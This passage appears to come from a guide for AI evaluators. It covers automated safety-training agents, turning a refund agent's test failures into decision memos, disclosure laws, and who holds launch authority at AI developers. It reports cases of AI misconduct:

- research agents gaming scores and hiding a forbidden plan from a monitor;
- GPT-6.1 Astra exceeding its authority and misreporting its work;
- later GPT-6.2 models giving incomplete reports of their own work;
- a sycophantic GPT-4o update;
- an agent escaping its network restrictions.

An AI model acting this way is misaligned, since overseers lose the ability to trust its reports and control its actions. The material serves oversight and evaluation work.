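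For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, described it in a short paper and wrote the code. A separate monitor checked that the method did not use test data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, received its scores and tried again. The agents could see and build on one another's results.

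Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

Raising a score from 0.60 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect, would close half the gap. The researchers combined the shares for each benchmark with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero, so a method had to improve on every benchmark to do well. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

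The agents improved the scores for all ten failures. Anthropic reports in its post on the study that they closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The top method for each failure also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and most did well in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, which supports testing a failure in several ways.

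The comparison with people is much more limited. The researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, covering seven of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not see its results and revise it. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But it was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably inflated its score. Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents look for promising methods, and people then refine them.

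The researchers also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This result is less convincing than the main experiment because Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same type of audit that produced the final score. It also covers only the ten chosen failures, whereas the released model had to do many other things well.

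A monitor confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, the agent made training data that copied a benchmark's format, or hid a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts, but the monitor may have missed some cheating. Anthropic warns that future models may be harder to catch.

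If these methods spread, evaluators will probably spend less time waiting for someone to propose a training fix and more time checking fixes. They would have to rerun the winning methods, keep some tests hidden and look for damage to abilities that nobody had measured. A mistake in the test would also do more harm, because agents could make hundreds of attempts to exploit it. The agents need a benchmark to improve on, so someone still has to notice a new kind of failure and work out how to measure it.

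Training is also not always the right place for the fix. The agents in this study could only submit a trained model, so none could have added the missing account check to the shop's refund tool.

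## Giving findings to product, policy and legal teams

The payments team needs two weeks to build the account check that would stop the refund agent from paying strangers, and its engineers have other work to do. Colleagues who didn't run the test will decide whether the team gets that time, so the evaluator has to explain the finding to them in terms of customers, money, rules and legal duties.

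### What each reader decides

Product managers choose features, limits and dates. The refund agent's product manager could lower the $200 limit, leave out store credit or move the launch, so a failure rate is useful only if the evaluator connects it to one of these choices. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers working with generative AI, about 80% of survey respondents reported at least one responsible-AI practice, but only 14.2% reported adversarial testing or red teaming. The product managers interviewed tended to adopt small steps that didn't slow development or need a senior manager's approval. The evaluator should list such a step among the options if one exists.

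Policy staff write the usage rules and decide how to enforce them. At Anthropic, the Safeguards team does both this work and the testing, so the evaluator and the policy staff who read the findings may be close colleagues. At the shop, they work in different departments.

Legal staff judge what the company must do and disclose. They need to know what happened, when, to whom, and what records exist. Executives decide whether to accept the remaining risk, so they need to know the range of possible losses and what could happen if the company does nothing.

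Readers also look for different things in the same report. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on earlier research to describe developers as often concerned with reproducing a failure, and policy teams as often concerned with compliance and the company's reputation. Twelve chat logs would help developers much more than policy teams.

The evaluator can save time by asking each reader before the test what they will need and how soon. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) contrasts AI red teams, which often lack clear reporting procedures, with cybersecurity red teams, which agree with the host organisation beforehand on scope, disclosure and timelines for fixes.

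### From test rates to customers and money

To turn the refund agent's failure rates into monthly figures, the evaluator needs numbers that the test can't supply. These are assumptions, and the memo should mark them as such:

- The shop receives 50,000 refund requests a month. (It has about 100,000 refund chats, but half only ask a question, such as when the money will arrive.)
- 1% of the requests are unauthorised.
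- The average refund is $120.
- Support staff cost $24 an hour. They spend 20 minutes helping a customer the agent wrongly refused, which costs $8, and would spend two minutes approving a refund.

The shop therefore receives 500 unauthorised requests and 49,500 legitimate ones a month. In the test, the original agent paid 3% of the unauthorised requests and refused 2% of the legitimate ones. At those rates, it would pay 15 wrong refunds a month, totalling $1,800, and refuse 990 legitimate requests.

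| Option | Wrong refunds a month | Customers wrongly refused a month | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch the original agent | 15 ($1,800) | 990 | None at launch |
| Rewrite its instructions | 5 ($600) | 4,455 | A few days' work |
| Enforce the account check | No failures in the test | About 1,240 | Two weeks' work, about $20,000 |
| Have staff approve every refund | No test data | About 1,485, if staff make as many mistakes as they do now | About $40,000 a month |

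The rewritten instructions would save the shop $1,200 in wrong refunds, but the agent would refuse 3,465 more customers, and helping them would cost the shop about $27,700. This option had looked like a partial success in the test.

More surprisingly, the account check doesn't pay for itself on these figures, even before counting the engineers' time. Compared with the original agent, it saves $1,800 but adds about 250 false refusals, which cost about $2,000.

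The figure of 250 customers is extrapolated from two extra refusals in a test of 400. The 95% confidence interval for the check's false-refusal rate runs from 1.4% to 4.5%, or about 670 to 2,250 customers a month, so the test can't show that the check is worse than the original. Both extra refusals came from merged accounts, which the payments team can count and correct before launch. After that, the check should refuse about as many honest customers as the original agent does.

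### The decision memo

The evaluator writes this memo to the product manager just over three weeks before launch:

> The payments team must decide by Friday, three weeks before launch, whether to spend the next two weeks building an account check into the refund tool. In our tests, the refund agent paid 12 of 400 people who had no right to a refund, each time in store credit. These payments harm account holders, who have to wait for us to repay them, and the shop, which can't recover credit once someone has spent it. We have high confidence that the weakness exists, because we can reproduce it, and moderate confidence in the failure rate, which could be anywhere from 1.7% to 5.2% on requests like ours. We have low confidence in the monthly figures, which assume 50,000 requests, 1% of them unauthorised, and an average refund of $120. Launching as planned would mean 15 wrong refunds ($1,800)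 and 990 honest customers refused each month, and it breaks our agreed limit of no wrong payments in the test. Rewriting the instructions would mean 5 wrong refunds and 4,455 honest customers refused each month, and it breaks both our limits. With the check, the agent paid no wrong refunds in our test, and it would refuse about 1,240 honest customers a month, fewer once we correct merged accounts. The check has a one-time cost of about $20,000, while having staff approve every refund would cost about $40,000 a month in staff time. We recommend building the check, correcting the merged accounts and repeating the full test one week before launch. If the check isn't ready, we recommend launching with staff approval, as we agreed. The owner is the payments team's engineering lead. Our advice would change if the check takes longer than two weeks, the shop drops store credit, or the retest finds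 a wrong payment or more than 12 false refusals.

The decision comes first because a busy product manager may read only the first few lines. The confidence entry has three parts because a single "high" would also seem to cover the guess about fraud. The evaluator could take some of its wording from the decision record that Palia and colleagues propose. The deadline is Friday because the work takes two weeks, so a manager who hasn't answered by then has effectively chosen one of the other options.

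Each assumption should have someone who can correct it. The finance team knows the average refund, and fraud staff can estimate the share of unauthorised requests. If the true share were 0.2%, the original agent would make only three wrong refunds a month, and the product manager could reasonably ask why the check should come before other work.

### If fraudsters learn of the weakness

The memo assumes that people will attempt fraud about as often as they do now. But the weakness is easy to find, since a stranger only has to ask for store credit, and anyone who finds it can tell others. These are three possible months with the original agent:

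| What fraudsters do | Unauthorised requests | Wrong refunds | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | 500 | 15 | $1,800 |
| Make ten times as many requests, all for store credit | 5,000 | 300 | $36,000 |
| Also share a request that works 70% of the time | 5,000 | 3,500 | $420,000 |

The second row uses a failure rate of 6% because all 12 wrong payments came from the 200 requests for store credit. The 70% figure comes from repeating one successful request ten times, so it is a very rough estimate.

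With fraud at today's level and the merged accounts corrected, the check would take about 11 months to recover its cost. An executive might reasonably launch first and build the check later, relying on the one-day hold on new credit and a daily look at the payment ledger. But this would mean openly giving up a limit the team had agreed on. If attempts rose tenfold, the check would recover its cost in under three weeks.

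The rewritten instructions would be a poor choice in either case. If all four of their wrong payments were also in store credit, they would save about $24,000 a month after a tenfold rise, which is still less than the extra support costs.

The check may not stop every attempt either. It had no failures in 200 store-credit requests, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 75 wrong refunds in 5,000 attempts. The engineers' code review should reduce that doubt.

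The recommendation therefore depends mainly on how likely fraudsters are to find the weakness, which the test didn't measure. The evaluator should tell the executive this and ask the fraud investigator how quickly similar tricks have spread.

### Restating the finding for policy and legal staff

A policy colleague doesn't need the confidence interval or the engineering estimate. The evaluator could write:

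> Under our rule, only the account holder can receive a refund. In testing, the agent broke this rule 12 times in 400 attempts by giving store credit to other people. The payments team can enforce the rule in code, but we need two decisions from you first. May someone collect a refund for their husband or wife? And what should we do with an account if its user keeps asking about other people's orders?

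The first answer affects the code as well as the rulebook. If the policy team allows spouses to collect refunds, a check that compares only the two accounts will wrongly refuse those refunds.

A legal colleague needs facts that will still be clear a year later:

> Four weeks before launch, we tested the refund agent in a copy of the shop with invented customers and money. It issued store credit to someone other than the account holder in 12 of 400 unauthorised requests. No real customer lost money. We have kept the chats, tool calls and ledger entries, and the payments team is working on a fix. If this happened after launch, would we have to notify the customer or anyone else, and how quickly would we have to repay the customer? Marketing wants to say that "only you can claim your refund". Can we say that?

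This version leaves out the monthly losses because they are forecasts, and a later reader might think they had already happened. It also avoids words such as "negligent" and "breach", which are legal conclusions. The evaluator should still state the failure plainly, because a vague sentence such as "The agent showed unexpected refund behaviour" would not protect anyone if a customer later lost money.

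### Findings that changed products

Two cases at Anthropic show how a finding can change a product without stopping its release. In the first, the spam risk in the computer-use tool led to the detection methods and account controls described earlier. These let enforcement staff act against the few customers who abused the tool while most could use it normally. The company also added protections against prompt injection. It gave no figures for how much spam the tool could produce or how well the controls worked, so outsiders can't judge whether the response was enough.

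The second case is the election banner. During 2024, Anthropic held more than a dozen rounds of testing with outside policy experts to look for inaccurate information and unequal treatment of candidates and issues, and to check how often the model refused harmful requests. The company also tested before elections in India, South Africa, Mexico, the United Kingdom, France and the European Union. *Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* (2024) describes combining this expert testing with large automated evaluations. Experts can find a problem that nobody has written a test for, and automated evaluations can then check for it across many more questions.

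Claude could give users outdated voting information. Further training could not have solved this completely, because a polling place can change after training ends. The interface needed to change, and a banner that sent users to TurboVote, a voting-information service, could be added without changing the model.

"Election risk" covers both voters with honest questions and campaigns that create fake content. A banner helps only the voters, so deliberate misuse needed a different response. In May 2024, Anthropic expanded its usage policy to address influence campaigns, voter targeting and impersonation. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* for 2026 explains that the company enforces its election rules with its classifiers and threat-intelligence team.

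Anthropic used banners again for the 2026 US midterms, according to Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*. The banners link to the same service, which the non-profit Democracy Works runs. OpenAI put Democracy Works' information inside ChatGPT, where US users could see registration rules, deadlines and voting locations by 20 October, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). Democracy Works compiles the information with state and local election officials.

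A banner takes less work to build, but the model's answer may still be wrong and the user has to follow a link. OpenAI's method can put current information in the answer, but the company then depends on an outside supplier throughout the election. Either way, someone has to be responsible for the fix and revisit it before the next election.

### What persuades colleagues

In *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry*, Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) studied 23 practitioners from 17 companies through interviews and workshops. Fairness here meant whether AI systems treat groups of people differently. Technical staff tended to judge a model by its outputs. Product managers and designers knew more about customers' concerns but had trouble turning them into tests.

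The practitioners often closed this gap themselves. One product manager had everyone discuss, at regular team meetings, what the model's false alarms and missed cases would mean for users. A data scientist worked with user researchers on a glossary that explained fairness metrics through situations in a healthcare product. Another practitioner wrote training material in her spare time, and the company later gave it to all new employees.

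They also used procedures that colleagues already accepted. One data scientist's company had repeatedly rejected a fairness checklist. But it required every product team to complete a privacy questionnaire before launch, so the data scientist's team added its fairness questions to the questionnaire. People from other teams then began asking to work on fairness. The data scientist still worried that the arrangement wouldn't last and wanted senior managers to fund the work directly.

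These accounts are from before most companies built agents, and everyone in the study had already worked on fairness. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) is broader and more recent, covering 161 studies published up to August 2025. In those studies, many technical employees lacked training in explaining test results to managers and compliance staff. Product managers and compliance staff often felt unprepared to state their goals in a form engineers could use.

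Across the studies, practitioners described four arguments that could win support from their leaders:

- Better tools and procedures can make the work take less effort.
- The work protects long-term profit and the company's reputation.
- Customers are asking for it.
- Current or expected regulation requires it.

The argument from regulation seems to work especially well in companies that already have strong legal and compliance departments. Customer demand can persuade people when it is specific. In two of the studies, work on explaining AI decisions gained support once colleagues saw that customers wanted it. For the refund agent, a letter from a customer who had lost a refund might therefore be more persuasive than a general statement about trust.

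Several studies warned that when safety work is justified by profit, companies may do only the work that helps their image or income. In the refund agent's case, the check barely pays for itself at today's fraud level, but without it account holders would still lose money. The evaluator should include the business figures without making them the only reason to act.

Most of this evidence comes from asking practitioners what worked. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments, so the evidence can't show which argument works best.

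*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on whether a vivid story makes people think harder about harm. (RAI stands for responsible AI.) The researchers first observed a technology organisation whose governance team had prepared templates and training. A data scientist there skipped a template's sections on fairness and validation, and another team filled in its assessments afterwards to show clients that it had complied.

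The researchers then asked 29 practitioners, most of whom weren't already advocates of responsible AI, to look for possible harms in their own projects. Everyone did one task without stories. For a second task, some read ordinary stories about harm, and others read stories written to be concrete, severe and surprising. In one of these, maintenance software delays repairs to the only lift a disabled employee can use, because few people use it.

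| | Ordinary stories | Vivid stories |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the first task, without stories | 7.5 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Average time on the second task, with stories | 8.3 minutes | 16.6 minutes |
| New categories of harm in the second task | 0.31 per person | 1.38 per person |

The difference is large, but spending more time thinking doesn't necessarily make a product safer. Participants always did the task without stories first, so practice or tiredness may have affected the change in each group. The study also couldn't establish a lasting effect. A language model invented the stories, and some were too dramatic for readers to relate to.

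An evaluator can include a real transcript in the memo, such as a chat in which a stranger asked for a card refund, was refused, then asked for store credit and received a code. The failure rate should appear next to the transcript, because a vivid example can make a rare failure seem common.

Talking findings through with colleagues may also help. For *The Conduit by which Change Happens*, Solyst, Wilcox and Madaio (2025) held workshops with 21 people who teach colleagues about responsible AI. They found that much of this learning happens when people reflect together on a product's effects and work out what a principle means in practice, but that current training takes little account of this. Sitting down with the product manager for half an hour to read a failed chat may therefore be more useful than writing a longer memo.

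### Single scores and exaggerated findings

A single score is easy to communicate. A product manager in Deng and colleagues' 2023 study rated the fairness work on each model feature from 1 to 10, because "Engineers, they just don't like low scores". Other participants also found numbers persuasive but worried that they left out much of what fairness means.

The refund agent shows how misleading such a score can be. If the evaluator counts the share of all test cases handled correctly, the original agent scores 97.5% and the version with the account check scores 98.75%. But half the test cases were unauthorised requests, compared with 1% of real requests. When the cases are weighted to match real requests, the original scores 98.0% and the version with the check scores 97.5%, which reverses the ranking. An executive who saw only the second pair of scores might cancel the fix.

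Reporting wrong refunds and false refusals separately avoids this. If a manager needs one number, the evaluator can give the one most relevant to the decision, as long as the other appears on the same page.

The evaluator can also lose colleagues' trust by exaggerating. A memo headlined "$420,000 a month at risk" would get attention, but the figure is based on assuming ten times as much fraud and a success rate from ten repeats of one request. When the first month's loss turned out to be $1,800, the product manager would probably doubt the next warning. "The check eliminates fraud" would be just as wrong, because a thief with a customer's password can still get through.

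The choice of comparison can exaggerate a result even when the data are correct. Nahar and colleagues say in their summary that people who read vivid stories spent ten times longer finding harms. That figure seems to come from comparing how much each group's time increased from the first task to the second. In the second task alone, those who read the vivid stories spent twice as long as the others. If an evaluator gives the actual minutes, anyone reading the findings can see both comparisons.

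A finding of few harms needs similar care. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that the kind of risk named in testers' instructions affected what they found about as much as the choice of model. If the shop had asked its testers to look only for rude replies, a clean result would have provided almost no evidence about refunds. A policy or legal colleague who wants to quote "no serious problems found" should also see what the testers were looking for.

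### Documents that use the findings

Evaluators' findings also go into documents for regulators and the public. The requirements in this table apply mainly to companies that develop large models:

| Document or law | Status | What the evaluator may have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| System card | A company practice, though it can also contain legally required information | Test results, known limitations and the conditions of each test |
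| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models | Voluntary, published in July 2025. The legal duties behind it began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026 | For the most capable models, evaluation methods and results for a report to the EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments for a public report on each new frontier model, and facts about serious safety incidents |
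| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Material for a published safety framework, and facts about serious safety incidents |

Anthropic's system cards cover safety tests and a model's abilities, limitations and training (Anthropic, 2025). Under SB 53, a developer can include the required public report in a system card, so a table an evaluator prepared for researchers may also serve as a legal disclosure.

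The EU code is one way for a company to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act. A company that doesn't sign the code must show in another way that it meets the same duties. The code's safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause harm on a very large scale.

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of models above that computing threshold must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act gives large developers 72 hours to report. An evaluator who finds a possible incident should tell legal staff straight away, because a deadline may pass before the investigation ends.

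SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Legal staff therefore have reason to ask exactly what a phrase like "below our threshold" means. The evaluator can help by keeping the original count, the test conditions and any doubts next to each sentence meant for publication.

Even then, outside readers may not trust the result. Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova, in *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?* (2024), interviewed 19 legal and civil-society experts in 2023 about documents such as system cards. Many thought companies might showcase their most praiseworthy models instead of their riskiest, put end users second, or shift responsibility for safe use onto those users. They also worried that governments and campaigners would rely too much on transparency to produce change. The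 group was small and mostly American, and the interviews took place before SB 53 and the EU code. An evaluator can address part of the first concern by making sure the card includes regressions and failed tests.

These readers need different amounts of detail. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic had promised to give evaluation results to the public, government, staff, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust under an earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. For outside audits, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends a full report that includes the reasoning, plus a standard public summary of the scope, level of assurance and conclusions. An evaluator could prepare findings the same way and keep details that would help an attacker out of the public version.

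None of these laws would require the shop to publish a report on its refund agent, since it built the agent on another company's model. Its legal staff would look first at consumer and data-protection law. The model's supplier might still want to hear about the failure, but the shop should explain that the check was missing from its own refund tool. Otherwise the supplier could spend weeks looking for a fault in the model.

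## Who decides on a launch, and what an evaluator can do when overruled

The decision memo recommended building an account check for the refund agent, with staff approval as the fallback. Suppose the payments team misses its deadline for the check. In the test, the version ready for launch still paid four of 400 strangers, all in store credit. The product manager wants to launch it without staff approval.

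The manager has a good argument. At today's level of fraud, the shop would lose about $600 a month to wrong refunds, while staff approval would cost about $40,000. But the team agreed before the test that a single wrong payment would make staff approval necessary, and the evaluator expects fraudsters to find the weakness. Whose decision stands depends on the powers the company has given each.

### From advice to a veto

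| Evaluator's power | What it would mean for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Advise | The product manager reads the memo and can ignore it |
| Require a written answer | The manager can still launch, but must write down the reasons and who accepts the risk |
| Delay | The launch waits until a more senior person has reviewed the objection |
| Block | The launch can't happen until the agent passes the test |

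A company can give an overruled evaluator the right to a written answer with very little effort. A manager who has to sign a reason for abandoning an agreed limit may look harder for an alternative, although this right doesn't block a bad launch.

A veto gives the evaluator much more power but has its own drawbacks. Product teams may tell the evaluator less if anything they say could stop their launch. The evaluator also gets blamed for delays, and could set easier criteria to avoid that blame.

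A company can make a launch depend on a group's approval or a test result instead of one person's decision. Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board, for example, had to approve every feature that used a language model. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", so a bad result could stop the company's own staff from using the model. Alignment here means how far a model does what its developers and users intend. With a test, the evaluator doesn't have to argue with a manager on launch day, although someone still has to choose the passing score and could later lower it.

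### Release authority at three developers

At Anthropic, launch decisions rest with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff responsible for carrying out the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The version effective from 8 July requires a Risk Report on the catastrophic risks of the company's models every three to six months. The report goes to both of them, and they "will make the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any deployment plans that follow from it.

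They then share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect members of its board. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if the company's case relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger that other developers' models already create.

Internal experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The criticism goes to the two decision-makers and later to the board and the trust, so an evaluator's written objection can reach them even if the evaluator doesn't attend their meetings. But Anthropic can release a new model before the next Risk Report, although it promises a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable. The policy also covers only catastrophic risks, so it doesn't settle who decides on a launch when a model gives bad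 voting information or helps with refund fraud.

At OpenAI, the evaluators' results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company. It reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and advises on whether the model is "safe enough to deploy", as OpenAI puts it. Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, "OpenAI Leadership can approve or reject these recommendations", and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. The committee can also delay a release until the company has dealt with a safety concern, Peters reported in The Verge in September 2024.

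These arrangements are changing. Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). That month, OpenAI also dissolved the Preparedness team and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an automatically generated summary of press reports. The team's job listings describe the testing for severe risks, so evaluators who do that work may now report to different managers.

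OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages: research, use by employees, and release to the public. A model needs a safety review to advance from one to the next. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the resulting decisions, so it is unclear when it has to.

Google DeepMind gives the decision to committees. Under the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, corporate governance bodies approve the response when a model comes close to a dangerous capability. These include bodies such as the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Safety Compliance Council. A council can resist pressure better than one employee, but finding out afterwards who was responsible for a decision is harder.

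None of the three companies lets the person who ran the test veto a launch. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes closest, because the job includes approving development and deployment decisions.

### What Anthropic changed about pausing

Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The company dropped that general promise in its February 2026 rewrite. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, which could make the world less safe.

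Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could automate the company's AI research or dramatically speed up AI progress:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

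If a competitor has just one better safeguard, Anthropic promises to make a "significant effort" to match it but does not promise to delay. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks doing so is appropriate.

OpenAI had already moved in a similar direction. According to Fortune (2025), its April 2025 framework allowed the company to release a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would not release anything above "medium" risk.

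Anthropic's change makes it harder for an evaluator to win an argument for delay. Under the old promise, missing safeguards were enough to require a pause. Now an evaluator who wants to invoke a commitment to delay must also show what competitors have built and how well they protect it, and testing Anthropic's own model can't reveal either. A defender of the new policy could say that executives would have rewritten the old promise as soon as it became expensive, but an evaluator might still prefer a rule that the company would have to break in public.

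### Two launches at OpenAI

OpenAI overruled some of its testers when it released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, according to the company's own account. Automated tests had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in a comparison with the old version seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and did not explicitly report sycophancy.

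OpenAI then had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good numbers. It chose to launch, started withdrawing the update within days, and later called the launch the wrong decision.

The user trial deserved less weight than it got. People often enjoy flattery, so a trial of which version they like could favour the sycophantic one. The good result was therefore weak evidence against the testers' impression, and OpenAI had no separate test for sycophancy that could have shown whether the testers were right.

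After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. Deception, unreliability and personality problems could now block a release even if the company couldn't measure them precisely and user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try new versions early.

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, confirmed the main reason on the record, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", or in how it told users about the work it had done (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In November, OpenAI named GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back.

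Only Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports other details, including the finding that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes relied on external tools when this was unsafe. Mint also notes that the agent that escaped its network restrictions on 20 September was a different model, although the two stories appeared within days of each other. None of this shows who made the decision or by how much the model missed the standard.

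| | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off | Internal tests found that it exceeded its authority and misreported its work |
| Evidence in favour | Good automated tests and satisfied users | Less "laziness", meaning that it gave up less often on hard tasks |
| Decision | Launch, then withdrawal | No release |
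| Main evidence about the decision | OpenAI's detailed account | Jain's remarks, a line in a later OpenAI post, and press reports |

OpenAI may have learned to listen to its testers, but other factors could also explain why it held back the next version in 2026. This time the evaluators had test results instead of a feeling, and they could describe the fault. The product could also do more damage, since an agent that exceeds its authority takes actions, while a sycophantic chatbot mostly produces text. The decision came two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. And the company had already released GPT-6 Astra, so the delay probably hurt it less.

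Afterwards, OpenAI planned to investigate what had made the model worse and keep refining it, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The GPT-6.2 models have given incomplete reports of their own work, which suggests that the problem has not completely gone away. By November, the company had introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

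### How much influence ethics staff have had

Researchers were studying this problem before AI developers had safety frameworks. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations about what helped or hindered responsible-AI work. The practitioners said their organisations mostly acted in response to outside pressure. They also described a lack of accountability and incentives that worked against them.

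Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 professionals who worked on AI ethics in industry. Many companies had already created jobs dedicated to this work, but the people in them still had little formal authority and weren't in charge of the products they wanted to change. They made progress by taking opportunities as they arose, building reusable tools, and presenting ethics as preparation for regulation or as part of product quality.

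That approach could move the work forward, but it also narrowed it, because a harm that is neither a legal problem nor a product defect is hard to raise in those terms. For example, the refund agent might put support staff out of work and still be lawful and popular with customers.

Both studies relied on people who do ethics work, so they are better evidence of how those people see their own influence than of how often products changed. Product managers might have described the same disagreements differently.

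More recent research suggests that much of the problem remains. The practitioners in Deng, Balayn and colleagues' review still relied on business and regulatory arguments, and many of the agent developers Lee and colleagues interviewed had limited ownership of risks.

The largest AI developers have changed the formal position of safety work since 2020 by naming officers and committees in published policies. The recent studies contain little evidence about whether this has given individual evaluators more influence. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision suggests that test results can stop a major release, but it is only one case.

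### Inside the product team or outside it

An evaluator who works in a product team knows the product well and hears about new features early in their design, when changing them takes almost no work. But the evaluator's manager may also be responsible for the launch date. If the evaluator objects too often, colleagues may stop including them, and the manager may give them a worse performance review.

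A separate team has more freedom to object, but it depends on product teams to tell it what they are building, and it may not see a product until a few weeks before launch. OpenAI reportedly ended its Preparedness team and moved the work into other groups. That might bring evaluators closer to the people who train the models, or it might leave nobody independent enough to object, which was the concern in the press reports.

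Outside evaluators don't depend on the company for promotion, but they have usually seen the least. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late. A model can do serious damage while only employees are using it, and the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model alone doesn't cover. The break-in at Hugging Face supports the argument, because it happened during an internal evaluation. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion, since it was already preparing to work inside AI companies.

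A company can also combine these arrangements. The shop could have a liaison in the agent team and have the evaluator report to someone with no launch target, such as the head of risk. The liaison would hear about problems early, and the evaluator would be freer to object to a launch. This probably works better than either alone, though the case for it rests on experience and argument rather than controlled comparisons.

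### Outside evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge. These evaluators are meant to have an insider's knowledge while keeping an outsider's freedom.

By mid-October, Anthropic had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), said the team would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face.

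Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. But Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but it still has a reason to keep Anthropic happy. Non-profits that can raise their own funding avoid this problem.

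OpenAI's start was more difficult. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the company dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Outsiders can't tell from the public statements who is right. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If they are, evaluators could learn less from OpenAI's staff even with full access to its files.

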